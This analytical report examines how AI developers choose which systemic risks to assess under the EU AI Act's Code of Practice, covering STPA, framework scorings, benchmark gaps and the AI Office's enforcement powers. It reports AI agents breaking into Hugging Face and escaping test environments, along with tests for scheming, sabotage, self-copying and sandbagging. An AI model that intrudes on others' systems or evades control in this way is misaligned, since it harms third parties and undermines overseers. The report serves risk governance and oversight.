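That rival is system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain for people who want to use it on real projects. Analysts study how people, teams and software direct one another, and look for ways in which this could fail to prevent harm. Mylius describes four stages:

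1. The analysts list the losses that nobody should accept, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. It includes the instructions that controllers give, called control actions, and the information they get back.
3. For each control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to let it last too long or stop too soon.
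4. They write loss scenarios, which explain how each of these unsafe control actions could come about.

In a developer's decision to release a model, for example, the loss is serious harm to users, and the hazard is that the public can use a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities. The controller is a release committee, which relies on reports from testers and from the staff who monitor the company's products. Its control action is to approve the release.

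| How the approval could be unsafe | What happens | A scenario that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| The committee doesn't give it | Customers keep using an older model with a known flaw, although a safer one is ready | Staff report the dangers of releasing a model but never the dangers of waiting |
| The committee gives it when it shouldn't | The public gets a model that can do more than its safeguards allow for | Testers examined an earlier version, and nobody told the committee that engineers had since added new tools |
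| The committee gives it too early | The model goes on sale before the outside testers have reported | The company has announced a launch date, and the committee takes the testers' silence as good news |
| The approval lasts too long | A year later the chatbot remembers every conversation, and some users have become dependent on it | The approval has no end date, and the product team can add features without asking again |

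Each scenario suggests a remedy. For the last one, the company could make an approval lapse whenever the product changes significantly.

In the last scenario, the loss can occur without anyone breaking a rule. The testers tested the model they were given, the committee judged it correctly, and the product team had permission. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) says a strength of STPA is that analysts can use it to find cases where every component works properly and a loss still occurs.

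Analysts could also identify the risk from heavy chatbot use from the last scenario, without consulting a catalogue. But they would pursue it only if they had counted harm to users' mental health as a loss in the first stage. STPA is therefore better at finding new ways a harm can occur than at finding new harms.

Mylius's own demonstration lists six losses to the AI company, including stolen intellectual property and damage to reputation. Analysts who used that list would notice a manipulated election only if it hurt the company. Mylius acknowledges that a full analysis might add other people's losses, such as harm to national security. A developer that wants to find unlisted systemic risks would have to add them, and could start with the five broad types of risk in the Code.

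### Does STPA find risks that other methods miss?

Mylius applied STPA to a published plan for supervising an AI agent that does research inside a company. Mylius began with 18 hazards, followed one of them, a leak of confidential data, and developed scenarios for four unsafe control actions. In one scenario, staff delay shutting the system down because they are under pressure to finish their research. This is a believable danger that a test of the model alone wouldn't reveal. But Mylius worked from a written plan, without a developer's internal data, so the exercise can't show whether any company had overlooked this danger.

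Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary developer based on real companies' public documents. They found these documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. They also described how safeguards could weaken through ordinary use, such as when staff keep granting small exceptions. They haven't confirmed that any of this happens in practice, and they think other analysts would plausibly produce a different set of hazards from the same sources.

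There is more experience with STPA outside AI. In a pilot at Google that Mylius cites, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in the company's own systems. Doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. In a presentation on STPA, Kim recounts that two people spent three months analysing a US missile defence system that engineers had already checked by standard methods. The two analysts found so many flaws that the government delayed deployment by six months. Teikari, who reviewed four methods for the Finnish research centre VTT in 2014, reports that in some systems STPA has found faults that the older methods had missed.

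These results are encouraging, but in the missile case STPA was used after the older methods. The London workshops suggest that almost any second search will find something new, so different people repeating one of the older methods might also have found the flaws. A Japanese spacecraft study that Kim describes is better evidence, because STPA found everything in an existing fault tree and further hazards as well.

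Mylius proposes a trial that would help settle the question for AI. One or two people at a developer would apply STPA to a single threat, compare their results with the risks the company had already identified, and record the cost and the number of new scenarios. The trial would be more informative if a second pair spent the same time on an ordinary expert workshop.

### When may a search stop?

Searches often stop because people run out of time. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in which hospital staff proposed 19 analyses, completed eight, and abandoned seven because the participants were too busy. An AI company with a launch date will also be tempted to stop early.

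No method can prove that a list is complete, but a developer can look for signs that more searching would add little. One sign is saturation, which means that new sessions stop adding risks to the list. Suppose six expert interviews add 12, 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0 risks. If all six experts work in computer security, another security expert would probably add little, but a child psychiatrist might add five more risks.

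With STPA, a reviewer can also check whether the analysts considered every control action in each of the four ways. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps in that stage too. But even a table with no empty cells covers only the system the analysts drew, so it won't show whether they left a customer out of the diagram.

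A stronger test is to have a second team repeat the search without seeing the first team's results. The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many risks both teams missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch.

In the London study, the two groups shared about 23 risks, counting each partial match as half. The second group had found a little over a third of the first group's 61 risks. If it found the same share of all risks, its own 72 were also a little over a third of the total, which would be 61 × 72 ÷ 23, or about 191. Potts and colleagues used a slightly different formula and estimated 190. Together the groups had found about 110 risks, so both had probably missed about 80.

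This estimate depends on every risk being equally easy to find and on the teams working independently. If some risks are obvious, both teams will find them, and the large overlap will make the estimate too low. Blind spots that the teams share also lower it. The figure of 190 can't account for most of the trouble with family doctors, because the diagram had steered both groups away from it.

AI developers may find independence especially hard to achieve. Their safety staff read the same papers and sometimes move from one company to another. They may also use AI to suggest scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues did this, and they warn that it can skew which scenarios analysts consider. Two teams that get ideas from the same model will agree more than they would if they had worked independently.

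A developer can also compare its list with incidents, as Shebl and colleagues did. It could freeze the list at release and count how many of the next year's serious incidents were of a kind on the list. If the list covered only 13 of 22, the developer should search for risks again. A high score would be less informative, because a risk such as an engineered pandemic won't appear in incident reports until it's too late for listing it to help.

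Before a release, a developer could reasonably stop searching once a second team with different backgrounds has searched separately and added no severe risk, and the list covers the serious incidents on record. It should resume the search when the model gains new abilities or people start using it in a new way. The second team will usually add something, given how little the two London groups agreed. If it adds nothing, the developer should check whether the two teams were really independent before stopping.

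## How well do the chosen risks cover the harms that matter?

Outsiders can seldom repeat a developer's search for risks, but they can compare its published list with independent research and real events. Researchers have scored safety frameworks against practice in older industries and checked whether popular AI tests measure what the Code asks about. Others have drawn up their own lists of risks from the academic literature. Real events are a stricter comparison, and two useful examples from 2026 are the sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok and an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face.

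### How the frameworks score on identifying risks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. They work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. The median score for risk identification was 16%. The overall scores also cover thresholds, safeguards and company governance, so a developer could do fairly well overall with a poor list of risks.

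| Score for risk identification | Developers |
|---|---|
| 32% | OpenAI |
| 26% | Anthropic |
| 22–23% | Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI |
| 11–17% | G42, NVIDIA, Magic, Amazon |
| 7% | Cohere, Microsoft, Naver |

A developer that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 47%, about three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from omitting provisions that at least one competitor has already adopted.

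The developers did best on known risks. Nine of the twelve monitor two to four areas, usually a mix of weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. OpenAI scored 63% for its coverage of known risks, and Google DeepMind scored 43%. But only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they had left out.

Cohere did give a reason for excluding nuclear and radiological risks and models that copy themselves. It used the measurability argument described earlier, writing that studies of these dangers were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency".

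No developer scored above 10% on finding unknown risks. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions testing for "emerging risks", but no framework describes a process for discovering a new category of danger. Developers did somewhat better at modelling how a risk leads to harm. Meta scored 41% because it publishes concrete threat scenarios, and xAI scored 31%. No developer publishes estimates of how probable or severe its scenarios are.

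These scores measure what developers have promised in one document. A company with careful staff would score badly if its framework were short, and a high score doesn't show that a company has kept its promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. They also deliberately chose a demanding standard, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop their methods.

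Some individual marks are debatable. OpenAI's 63% looks generous because it comes partly from dividing autonomy into several risks, including sandbagging and self-replication, which OpenAI's framework treats as research categories without thresholds. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, and the researchers scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. A gap of one or two points between developers means nothing, but twelve scores of 10% or less on the same criterion are harder to attribute to questionable marking.

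The standard suggests only four areas that a framework should include: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research. A developer could cover all four without mentioning discrimination, mental health or intimate images. The scores therefore measure how well developers cover the usual concerns of AI safety researchers, which are only some of the harms that matter.

### What developers report testing

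A framework may also be a poor guide to the tests a developer actually runs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at both frameworks and tests. For the summer edition, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. For risk assessment, the panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, and failed the other four companies.

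Risk identification is one of four indicators in a separate part of the index, on safety frameworks. Anthropic received the best grade in that part, a B-. The panel graded each part as a whole, so the index gives no separate grade for the choice of risks. The evidence sheets behind the grades are more useful here because they record which tests each company reported for its flagship model.

| Developer and model | AI research by the model | Scheming and misalignment | Manipulation |
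|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Reported | Reported | None mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Reported | Reported | Unclear |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None mentioned | Reported | Only through tests of deception and flattery |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

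The leading developers disagree most about manipulation. Anthropic tested whether its model could run two influence campaigns, one to discourage people from voting and one to polarise a country. It concluded that the model would still need substantial human direction for most of the work. Anthropic's framework did not require this test, since none of its thresholds depended on the result.

Google DeepMind studied conversations between people and its model. On some measures, the odds of belief change were up to 3.6 times as high as in a comparison without AI. This was no higher than for the previous model and stayed below the company's alert threshold.

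OpenAI and Mistral have both signed the Code, which makes manipulation a prescribed risk, yet the index lists manipulation tests as "not mentioned" for both companies' models. This doesn't prove a breach, because the AI Office may have received unpublished results. The entry also depends on how carefully someone read a long document. Meta has the same entry, but another sheet in the index records that Meta assessed its model's skill at social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access).

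### Do popular benchmarks cover the Code's risks?

Developers also report results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that anyone can give to a model. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. An AI model sorted the questions by which of the Code's listed capabilities and propensities each one tested. The researchers had first compared the model's sorting with experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions and found substantial agreement.

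More than 100,000 questions tested a model's tendency to make things up, and about 56,000 tested discriminatory bias. Only 31 concerned cyberattacks, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five concerned autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research, or whether it tended to collude with other AI models or come into conflict with them.

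This is almost the reverse of the developers' frameworks, which cover weapons and cyberattacks but not discrimination. The benchmarks mostly reflect what researchers could easily write questions about, and 96% of the bias questions come from a single benchmark built to measure bias.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the results under the four prescribed risks and reported that 88.2% of the questions related to harmful manipulation. That figure is misleading because they counted every question about bias or made-up facts as part of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. Many of the questions about made-up facts were ordinary exam questions, where a wrong answer may show only that the model didn't know something.

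The six benchmarks do have gaps on the dangerous capabilities, but these gaps don't show that developers left those capabilities untested. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a specialised test that they had found both OpenAI and Anthropic used. They also excluded coding benchmarks, and they acknowledge that companies commission confidential tests from outside experts. The index's evidence sheets describe many tests of AI research and misalignment that no exam-style benchmark could replace. The study shows that a developer can't demonstrate a full assessment by pointing to high scores on popular benchmarks.

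The number of questions is also a crude measure. One realistic task, such as breaking into a test network, can reveal more about a model's abilities than a thousand multiple-choice questions about network security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that benchmarks miss risks from using models in new fields and for new tasks, because test conditions differ from real use.

A newer project tries to make the tests more realistic. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, gave 18 models 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated workplace, with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish a task. A model might refuse a dangerous request in four versions and comply in the fifth. When the researchers counted only each model's worst answer to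 each item, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

On the project's public dashboard, seven of the nine developers have their lowest score on manipulation. This result is less certain than the others, because rewriting an item changed the harm it tested more often for manipulation than for any other risk. Across all four risks, a human checker judged that 83% of the sampled rewrites still tested the original harm.

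Emmerson and colleagues sorted their tests under only the four prescribed risks. The dashboard's grades therefore don't cover discrimination or mental health, and readers may not notice. Of 21 people who tried it, 20 said they understood what a score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it didn't represent. The project also illustrates how researchers build tools for the risks on an official list, which makes those risks even easier to measure than others.

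### Comparing the lists with the academic literature

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks that academics had written about into 13 categories. The risks came from 86 documents, selected from an initial 1,781. The table shows one reasonable way to match these categories with the Code and with two developers' frameworks.

| Categories from the literature | The Code | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind's framework |
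|---|---|---|---|
| Control; warfare | Prescribed | Partly tracked | Included |
| Security | Partly prescribed, as cyber offence | Partly tracked, as cybersecurity | Partly included, as cyberattacks |
| Democracy; information | Partly prescribed, as harmful manipulation | Outside | Partly included, as harmful manipulation |
| Discrimination; economy; environment; fundamental rights; harms to non-humans; power | Examples that developers draw upon | Outside | Outside |
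| Governance; irreversible change | Not among the named examples | Outside | Outside |

OpenAI's framework touches on three of the 13 categories and Google DeepMind's touches on five. The missing categories are mostly harms to society that build up without a weapon or a model escaping human control. Hacker and colleagues similarly describe the Code's four prescribed risks as largely limited to traditional AI safety concerns.

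The taxonomy doesn't support the conclusion that both companies have omitted most of the serious risks, because Uuk and colleagues didn't judge whether any of the risks was plausible. They describe their work as "purely descriptive". A category on their list is one that academics have worried about. Those academics may have been right, but a developer needs more than their concern before it spends weeks on an assessment.

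The AI Act also covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, while the researchers searched for writing about large-scale harm from AI in general. Developers couldn't test a model for some of the categories. For example, "governance" refers to regulators failing to keep up with AI. A developer can make that failure more or less likely, but can't measure it by experimenting on its model.

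Counting categories is misleading because their number depends on how finely the subject is divided. Google DeepMind covers five of the 13 categories, or 38%. One of the other eight, "Economy", includes job losses, inequality, financial instability and the exploitation of workers. If each of these were a separate category, there would be 16 categories, and the company's coverage would fall to 31% even though it assessed the same risks.

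Even people who start from the same law divide it differently. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorted the risks mentioned in the AI Act into four categories for the people who took part in the study:

- disruption of critical sectors, including through cyberattacks;
- harm to democratic processes;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and other serious risks to public health and safety;
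- harmful bias and discrimination.

The Code also names four risks, but it includes loss of control and leaves out discrimination. A developer that fully covered one set would have obvious gaps when measured against the other.

A longer list can still be incomplete. None of the 13 categories is about mental health. The harm from heavy chatbot use might fit under "irreversible change", which includes changes to human relationships, but a developer working through the categories could easily overlook it. The categories cover the risk from synchronised trading more clearly, since "economy" includes financial instability.

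To prove that a developer has omitted a risk, a critic has to show that the harm meets each part of the legal definition for that developer's model, and that the developer had no good reason to leave it out. A taxonomy can help with the second point. If a developer can't say why it left out concentration of power, for instance, it probably didn't consider that risk properly. It should be able to give a reason for each of the 13 categories, even if some reasons take only a sentence.

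### Grok's sexualised images

X came under investigation after people used Grok to make sexualised images. The Code mentions such harm only among its examples, so a signatory may decide that the risk isn't systemic.

xAI, which develops Grok, had published a framework in August 2025. As Future of Life Institute summarises it, the framework concentrates on malicious use and loss of control, with scenarios such as users getting around the model's safeguards, the model deceiving them, or the model helping with cyberattacks. It measures catastrophic misuse by expected deaths and economic damage, so a developer using that scale could record no catastrophe while very many people were being humiliated.

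The Future of Life Institute found tests of Grok 4.1 for deception, flattery and dangerous capabilities, and reported that the model was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor. Neither summary mentions tests for sexualised images. xAI may have run such tests without publishing them, or described them to the AI Office, so the public evidence shows only that this harm wasn't among the risks the company built its framework around.

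A better search method would probably not have changed that, because the Code's list of examples already includes such images. Testing for this harm also takes fewer resources than testing for biological weapons. Testers could get consent from a few adults, upload ordinary photographs of them, ask the chatbot to undress them, and count how often it complies.

The difficulty comes when the developer next decides whether the risk is systemic. xAI could have argued that people already made such images with much weaker models, which is the example Hacker and colleagues use to criticise the law. A critic could reply that a chatbot connected to a social network lets people produce an image and show it to a large audience far more quickly. That does increase the harm, but the increase may come more from the product's design and reach than from the model's advanced capabilities. And if a separate,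 smaller model generated the images, the duties for frontier models might not cover them.

So the case is weak evidence that xAI broke the Code but much stronger evidence that the legal category misses harms that matter. Investigators could still pursue X because the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess illegal content whatever technology produced it. A developer that doesn't run a large platform has no equivalent duty under that law.

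### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two of the Code's prescribed risks, cyber offence and loss of control, cover this kind of behaviour, although a single intrusion may fall short of the "large-scale" attacks in the Code's definition of cyber offence.

OpenAI had assessed both cyberattacks and misalignment in the months before. Future of Life Institute notes that the index's description of GPT-5.5 covers evidence up to 3 June. The agents may also have used a different model, so the description shows OpenAI's general approach rather than what it knew about those agents. For cyberattacks, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 hacking challenges on computers with offensive tools. For misalignment, it tested for deception, replayed the work of internal coding agents, and checked whether people could follow the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research,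 an outside testing organisation, looked for scheming and sabotage.

OpenAI found the model "slightly more misaligned" than earlier ones, but with no evidence of high severity. It also reported no evidence that the model had the inclination or the long-range autonomy to cause serious trouble inside the company. Its two examples of such trouble were a model copying itself out of OpenAI's systems and a model sabotaging OpenAI's research, both of which would harm OpenAI itself. Testers who had only these examples in mind might not have built a test for agents that attack another company.

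Testing the two risks separately can also miss a danger that depends on both. A hacking challenge shows whether a model can break into a system when told to, and a deception test shows whether it misleads people. Neither shows whether a skilled model given an ordinary task will choose to break into someone else's system to complete it.

Such behaviour is harder to catch in advance when agents are deployed at scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts an unauthorised break-in once in every 1,000 tasks. Testers who watch 50 tasks have a 95% chance of seeing no attempt. If the company then gives 1,000 agents one task each, and they act independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one attempts a break-in. The testers could have listed the right risk and written the right scenario, but still missed the behaviour because they ran too few trials.

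Adding a fifth risk to OpenAI's list wouldn't have fixed any of this. The index, published the same month as the intrusion, recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before it let staff use a model widely, "rather than after". Nobody can be sure that this would have prevented the intrusion, but the reviewers had identified the weakness from evidence that predated the intrusion.

Biological weapons raise the same doubt about named risks. They are on almost every developer's list, and an uplift study is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps people make them. The Future of Life Institute found no such study for any of the nine companies' current flagship models. Anthropic ran two for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which experts with doctorates tried to work out how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. For Opus 4.7, it relied on red-teaming and automated tests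 instead.

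## How can a regulator check that the chosen risks are adequate?

Outside researchers who score developers rely on what the companies publish, but the AI Office receives much more. Signatories of the Code send it unredacted Model Reports, except where national security laws require redactions. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has also been able to demand further information, test models itself and impose fines. The Office could still overlook a missing risk, because a report on the risks a developer found may contain very little about the ones it rejected.

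### What does the AI Office receive?

The Code's reporting rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, give the Office several documents at different times.

| Document | When the Office gets it | What it shows about the choice of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the company approving it | The general process, and the criteria for accepting risks |
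| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later | How the developer searched for risks, and which ones it found |
| Interim report, if the full one is late | Without delay | Why the developer considers the risks acceptable, but not how it searched |
| Updated Model Report | At least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | What has changed, and why |
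| Serious incident reports | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Harms that have already happened, including kinds the developer never listed |
| Records of key decisions | Only if the Office asks | Possibly, why the developer rejected a risk |

A developer may send the full Model Report late only if the Office believes it is acting in good faith. Even so, a model could be on sale for three weeks before any official can read how its developer looked for risks.

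### Must a developer list the risks it rejected?

Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe the process the developer used to search the Code's five broad types of risk. The report must also describe the systemic risks that stem from the model, with "a justification therefor". Neither requirement mentions risks that the developer considered and left out.

Suppose a developer writes that it reviewed all five types of risk, read the literature, interviewed 12 experts and found no systemic risks beyond the four prescribed ones. It has described a process and its results, so it could argue that it has complied.

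The AI Office could reasonably argue that Measure 7.3 covers the risks a developer removed from its list. The measure asks for the results of risk identification and "any information relevant to understanding them". The specific items it names follow the word "including", which the Code uses to introduce a minimum. An official can hardly understand why a list is short without knowing what the developer removed from it. Signatories have also accepted that they should interpret the Code in light of its purpose.

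But the drafters spelled out eight items under this heading, down to five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and could easily have added a list of rejected risks if they had wanted one. The Code also ties the level of detail to the size of the risk. The most defensible reading is that a developer owes the Office its reasons for leaving out risks it nearly included, but not for rejecting every idea from a brainstorming session. This reading rests on general wording, so a developer could contest it.

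Measure 10.1 fills part of the gap. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and show them to the Office on request. The Code's definition of risk assessment includes identification, so a decision to leave out a serious risk should count as key. But the Code doesn't define "key", and a developer might treat the removal of a doubtful candidate as routine.

The records may also be poor. A developer doesn't have to keep them in one place and may compile them only once the Office asks, so staff could be reconstructing a decision they made a year earlier. Signatories must keep some technical documentation for ten years, but that rule comes before the paragraph on key decisions and may not apply to it. The records also won't include risks that nobody at the company thought of.

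Companies that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, don't have to give the Office a Model Report or these records. For them, the Office has to rely on its powers under the AI Act.

### What could each power reveal?

A developer might list only the four prescribed risks, while officials suspect that it should also have included the harm from heavy chatbot use.

A regulator would probably begin by talking to the developer. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not sufficient, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on its AI Act help site.

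**Information requests (Article 91).** The Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a developer complies with Article 55. According to the law-firm commentary on Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, and a developer risks a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Officials could therefore ask which candidate risks the developer considered and why it rejected each one, which Measure 7.3 leaves out. They could also ask how often heavy users of the new model and the previous one show signs of dependence. If the developer has never measured this, it had little basis for concluding that the new model makes no difference to dependence.

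An information request works well for a risk that somebody at the company considered. It also works against developers that haven't signed the Code.

**The Office's own evaluations (Article 92).** The Commission can run its own tests of a model if the answers aren't good enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its scientific advisers. Testers could run thousands of long conversations in which simulated users describe delusions to the older model and the new one, and count how often each model agrees. If the older model agreed in 10% of them and the new one in 30%, the developer's claim that the risk hadn't grown would look weak. But because the users are simulated, the test couldn't measure the eventual harm to people's lives, such as withdrawal from friends.

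The Commission doesn't want to depend entirely on developers' facilities for such work. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported in September that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

**Alerts from the Scientific Panel (Article 90).** The Panel's 60 independent experts advise the AI Office and national authorities. The Panel can also alert the Office to systemic risks, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. This power is the best suited to a danger that every developer has missed, because most of the members work in universities and don't start from any company's list. But an alert must concern a concrete, identifiable risk. A member who believed that chatbots were slowly making people lonelier would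 need evidence about particular models, and much of that evidence belongs to the developers.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a developer to add safeguards only after an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, so the Commission can't use this power to find risks that the evaluation missed. A developer could also still argue that a risk doesn't count as systemic because the harm isn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

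**Fines (Article 101).** A developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines make it riskier to hide an omission only if the Office has a realistic chance of discovering it.

An example with invented numbers shows how large that chance has to be. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million, and assessing a doubtful risk would delay a release and cost €50 million. Even if the developer assumed that any fine would be the maximum, the expected fine would exceed the cost only if the Office had more than a one-in-six chance of catching the omission. With a typical fine of €100 million, the chance would have to exceed one in two.

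### Information from people outside the Office

Officials may learn about some omissions from people who saw them happen. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that when enforcement began, the Office opened a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with developers. The chairs of the Code's drafting groups had recommended such a channel a year earlier. An employee who saw managers remove a risk they had proposed from the list could tell the Office which document to ask for.

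Article 89 gives companies that build products on a model a separate right to complain. These companies may notice harms that the developer can't see. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, might find that a new version of the model ranks older applicants lower than the previous version did. A complaint would give officials a reason to ask whether the developer had considered discrimination, though one complaint wouldn't prove that the risk is systemic. Companies may also hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on.

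### How the Office can put a risk in front of every signatory

The Office can also influence the lists without opening a case. Under Measure 2.1, signatories must take into account relevant information that the Office or the Panel communicates to them "directly or via public releases", so a single published note could reach every signatory.

Suppose one developer reports privately that its newer models make heavy users measurably more dependent. The Office has to protect the company's confidential information, but it could publish the general finding without naming the company or revealing its data. Every other signatory would then have to consider the finding when it next compiled its list of risks, and the Office could ask each signatory for its conclusions.

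A signatory could still reject the risk, for example because it had better data showing that its model has no such effect. The Code also sets no deadline for responding to a note. For a developer's most capable models, officials could ask about the note at the six-monthly update of the Model Report.

This approach takes few resources and suits risks on which the evidence is still developing. Its main weakness is that the Office has to know about the risk first.

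On 3 August 2026, the Commission published a list of the large-scale harms that developers of the most advanced models must address, which named "threats to fundamental rights" beside the four prescribed risks. The list is some evidence of how the Commission reads the law, and it will please those who objected when the drafters took discrimination off the mandatory list. But it didn't make fundamental rights a fifth prescribed risk. It appeared in a general news item that gave no evidence about particular models, and the Code already includes fundamental rights among the types of risk that developers must consider when identifying risks.

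### What has the AI Office done so far?

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, probably on the 24th. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives that date. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

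Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

The subjects she described did not include how developers choose which risks to assess, though the Office may still have considered it. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55, which includes the duty to assess systemic risks. The requests are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether any developer had to explain why it had left out a risk.

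After the incidents in which AI agents escaped from their test environments, the Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Office asked how many such incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

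Her remarks show a limit of incident reports. A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and it is least likely to notice kinds of harm it never thought to monitor. When agents break into other companies' computers, they leave technical traces and injured parties. If the Office was still missing such cases, it will probably miss many more cases of gradual harm to users.

The Panel helped to write the November questions. One was what the two companies had changed in their risk assessment because of the incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Of the questions the Commission has made public, this one comes closest to addressing the choice of risks. The answers could show whether the companies had added, for example, a scenario in which an agent attacks a third party to complete an ordinary task. But the question concerns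 loss of control, which was already on the mandatory list.

The Office has understandably focused on the risks that have already caused damage. In October, finanzen.at's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) quoted Virkkunen as saying that the risks were then concentrated mainly in cybersecurity. An authority that mostly responds to incidents will learn much more about known dangers than neglected ones, so it needs a routine for examining the risks developers have left out, even when those omissions haven't caused a scandal.

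There is also a dispute about whether the law covers models still in development. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that view, the Office might have no formal way to question a developer about a danger from internal use until it had affected someone outside the company.

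### The Taskforce and the Panel

Two groups could help the Office notice omissions earlier. One is the Signatory Taskforce, in which the Office meets companies that have signed the Code. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Taskforce discussed how information about people's use of models could support risk assessments. This information is useful because harms like dependence on chatbots appear mainly in use. The Taskforce is a good place to agree on common methods, but it is unlikely to expose omissions, because a developer has little reason to volunteer a risk that would mean more work for itself and the other companies.

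The Panel is in a better position to do that. Its members serve for 24 months and can be reappointed, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. A special meeting on 9 October covered loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. On 23 November the members discussed their first areas of work, which include model evaluations, all four prescribed risks, and "socio-technical risks" (grouped with manipulation).

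"Socio-technical" usually refers to harms that arise from interactions between people and technology, so this area could include unfair hiring or heavy chatbot use. The Office also invited members to propose other topics. It is uncertain whether members will look far beyond the prescribed risks. Yoshua Bengio, a member, was among the chairs who urged the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier, but he is only one of the 60 members.

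### Can outside evaluators find a missing risk?

The Code requires most developers to have independent evaluators test their models, and the Office is working on how to assess those evaluators. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an independent evaluator as free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants generally liked the proposal but asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence.

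Better evaluators will improve the testing of risks already on a developer's list. They won't necessarily find others, because the Code requires outside tests only for systemic risks the developer has identified. For example, a developer that hasn't listed harm to mental health doesn't need to hire a psychologist to study it.

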